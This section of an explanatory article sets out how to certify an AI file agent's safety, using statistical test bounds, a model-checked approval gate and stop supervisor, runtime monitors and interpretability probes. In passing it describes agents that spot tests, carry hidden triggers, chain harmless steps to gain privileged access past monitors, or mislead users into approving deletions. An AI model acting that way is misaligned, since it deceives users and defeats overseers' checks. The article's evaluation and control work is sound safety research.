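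DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. Part of the disagreement is about the case's purpose. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for deployment. They add that its gaps reflect the state of the field. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of loss-of-control risks has separate sections on scope and key assumptions, both of which the reviewers had found unclear in the earlier case.

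### What the tests alone support

Suppose an evaluator has to certify three requirements for the file agent: it never deletes a file before approval, a stop always remains reachable, and the agent leaks a credential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The results below are invented, but a real evaluator would do the same calculations.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and software. The evaluator therefore begins by recording what was tested and under what conditions.

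| Assumption | Entry in the certificate |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact versions of the model, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and surrounding software |
| Environment | Copies of users' folders, simulated services and no internet access, with tasks drawn at random from recent requests |
| Labels | *delete* covers any loss of a file's contents, which a program finds by comparing the folder before and after each call; *leaked* becomes true when a credential leaves the sandbox |
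| Reset | Every run starts from a clean copy of the folder, with the agent's memory empty |

The evaluator should check each entry directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in three of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models reached real systems, a third party's test environment was misconfigured. An evaluator who had relied on the supplier's description would have recorded a false assumption.

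The evaluator decides in advance to run 6,000 different tasks once each, and the agent doesn't delete a file before approval in any of them. By the 3/n rule, the evaluator can certify with 95% confidence that the agent deletes a file prematurely in at most 1 in 2,000 tasks, but not that it never does.

The evaluator also saves snapshots at 500 points. From each snapshot, at least one copy of the agent reaches a stop, which proves EF *stop* for those 500 states. This does not settle whether AG EF *stop* holds, because agents with identical failure traces can differ on that requirement.

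A detector finds one leak in the 6,000 tasks, and a person confirms it. To find out how many leaks the detector misses, the evaluator plants 300 leaks in recorded runs, and the detector catches 270. The calculation then has three steps:

1. A detector that caught fewer than 85% of leaks would find 270 or more out of 300 less than 1% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be 99% confident that it catches at least 85%.
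2. If the expected number of detected leaks in 6,000 tasks were 5.01, the detector would find at most one only 4% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be 96% confident that the rate of detected leaks is below 5.01 in 6,000.
3. Dividing that rate by 0.85 gives a limit of 0.98 leaks in 1,000 tasks. The two risks of error add up to at most 5%, so the limit holds with 95% confidence.

The agent only just meets the requirement, as a second leak would have raised the limit to about 1.3 in 1,000. The certificate should also say that an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day could leak almost ten times a day and still be within the limit.

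### Moving the approval check into a gate

The first two requirements remain unproved. If nobody can change the agent, the evaluator should write "not established" beside each of them and report the limited results. If the developer can still change the software, a better solution is to move each requirement into a component small enough to check completely.

For deletion, that component is the permission gate, which sits between the agent and the file system. The model sends *ask* and *delete* to the gate. The user interface sends the user's *approve* and *cancel* directly to the gate, so the model cannot forge them.

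| State of the gate | *ask* | *approve* | *cancel* | *delete* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Show the question, go to Waiting | Ignore | Ignore | Block |
| Waiting | Ignore | Accept, go to Open | Go to Closed | Block |
| Open | Ignore | Ignore | Go to Closed | Delete the file, go to Closed |

In the certificate, *delete* now means a deletion the file system carries out, not a call the language model sends. A model checker can explore all three states while allowing the language model to send any call at any time. Deletion is possible only in Open, and only the user's approval leads to Open. So A[¬*delete* W *approved*] holds whatever the language model does, even if it recognises tests or has a secret trigger.

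The gate is also stricter than the formula. In the formula, *approved* stays true for ever, so one approval permits any number of deletions. The gate closes after each deletion, so every deletion needs its own approval.

A practical gate also has to record which file the user approved. With n files and one question at a time, it has 2n + 1 states: Closed, plus Waiting and Open for each file. A folder of 1,000 files gives 2,001 states, which a model checker can handle easily.

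The model checker proves that the design is correct, but the code may not match the design. For the three-state gate, the inputs *approve delete* produce a different response in each state, so the W-method needs only 12 tests. If the code has at most three states and passes all 12, it matches the table. The number of tests grows about fourfold with each extra state the evaluator allows for.

The developer could instead prove the code correct, which used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

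### Guaranteeing a stop

A similar component can guarantee that a stop remains reachable. The developer adds a supervisor, a small program that runs outside the agent's account. When the user sends *stop*, the supervisor ends the agent's process and closes the gate, without waiting for the model to read the message. A stop is then available from every state, so AG EF *stop* is true. The proof assumes that the agent cannot alter or block the supervisor.

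The evaluator tests the installed supervisor by sending 300 stop commands at random moments, including while the model is reasoning or scripts are running. The agent halts within five seconds every time. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of stop commands would miss that deadline.

### The finished certificate

The evaluator repeats the 6,000 tasks with the gate and supervisor in place, because both change the system. Suppose the detector again finds one leak.

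| | Never deletes before approval | A stop always remains reachable | Leaks in fewer than 1 task in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A[¬*delete* W *approved*] | AG EF *stop* | P<0.001[F *leaked*], over one task |
| Evidence | Model check of the gate, 12 tests of its code | Model check of the supervisor, 300 stop commands | One leak found in 6,000 tasks, 270 of 300 planted leaks caught |
| Result | Proved for all deletions through the gate | Proved for the design; fewer than 1% of stops take over five seconds (95% confidence) | Fewer than 0.98 leaks in 1,000 tasks (95% confidence) |
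| Further assumptions | The agent has no other way to delete files; the gate's code has at most three states | The agent cannot alter or block the supervisor | The agent meets the same mix of tasks in use and behaves as it did in the tests |
| Not proved | That users understand what they approve | That jobs already sent to other machines stop too | The leak rate when the agent has memories of earlier sessions or can tell tests from use |
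| Void after | A change to the gate or to the agent's access to files | A change to the supervisor or to the agent's permissions | A change to the model, prompt, tools, settings or mix of tasks |

The proof about deletion remains valid if the developer switches to a new language model, because it covers every call that any model could send. The leak limit becomes invalid after any change to the model, even one that only fixes the single leak.

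A certificate can also become outdated without any obvious change to the system. DeepMind's case was supposed to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that no measurable condition marked when it would stop being valid. They recommend stating in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. For the file agent, one trigger could be 16 detected leaks in 10,000 tasks after release, because an agent at the certified limit would reach that number less than 5% of the time.

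### Gates and monitors in practice

Several research systems already enforce rules on agents' actions while the agents run. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write rules that check an action before the agent carries it out. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions in tasks for embodied agents, which act in physical surroundings. The checks added only milliseconds to the running time.

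*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, also from 2025, compares agents with and without enforcement. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the constraints 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With enforcement, both figures rose to 100%. Task completion also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

Stronger guarantees can make an agent less useful. An agent protected by CaMeL, the prompt-injection defence that CaMeLoT extends, solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

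A score of 100% means that the agent broke none of the written rules. A gate cannot block a harmful action that no rule covers, and an agent may be able to combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Barrett and colleagues describe an agent that chains harmless-looking file reads, interface calls and configuration changes until it gains privileged access, with no single step triggering a monitor.

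The approval gate also depends on the user's judgement. An agent could describe a valuable file as temporary, or move different contents into a file after the user has approved its deletion. A user who sees fifty requests a day may stop reading them. The evaluator can test whether users notice misleading requests, and the developer can have the gate display the file's contents and cancel the approval if those contents change.

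Monitors can look for problems that are hard to write as rules. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. It starts with probes of the model's internal activations, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. Such a system can catch behaviour that nobody anticipated, but it also makes mistakes. A certificate should therefore give the system's measured detection rate, as the file agent's certificate does for the leak detector.

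### Evidence from inside the model

Behavioural evidence may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about this because models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

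Tools that read internal activations could provide some of the evidence that black-box tests cannot. For the file agent, a probe might detect whether the model represents a task as a test, which would help evaluate the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in use. Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 10% chance that the agent behaves worse when it believes that nobody is testing it, and a probe flags 90% of such agents and 5% of the others. If the probe does not flag this agent, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

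That figure depends on the probe's detection rate, which researchers can measure only on models known to have the fault, often because they trained it in. If the probe detects only half of the agents that developed the fault naturally, the chance falls only to 5.5% when it raises no alarm. The evaluator should therefore investigate any alarm before issuing the certificate, and should still run every behavioural test when there is no alarm.

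Lindsey says the worry about black-box monitoring makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations. The Anthropic team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

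In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using these methods for safety. Internal evidence therefore belongs on a separate line of the certificate, with the tool's error rates and the models they were measured on.

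### Outside reviewers and official requirements

Readers of a certificate also need to know what the evaluator was allowed to see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives this information at the start. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report and calls the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers can therefore see that METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and did not run its own tests of the model.

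The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets expectations for developers of the most capable models. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model and relevant information about it, and developers should normally bring in independent external evaluators. Developers must explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The last row of the file agent's certificate does the same for each requirement.

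The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued two relevant documents in early 2026. One, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The other, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, but the precision of the wider estimate also depends on how many different questions the evaluator tries. The file agent's certificate covers users' requests in general, so its evaluator ran 6,000 different tasks.
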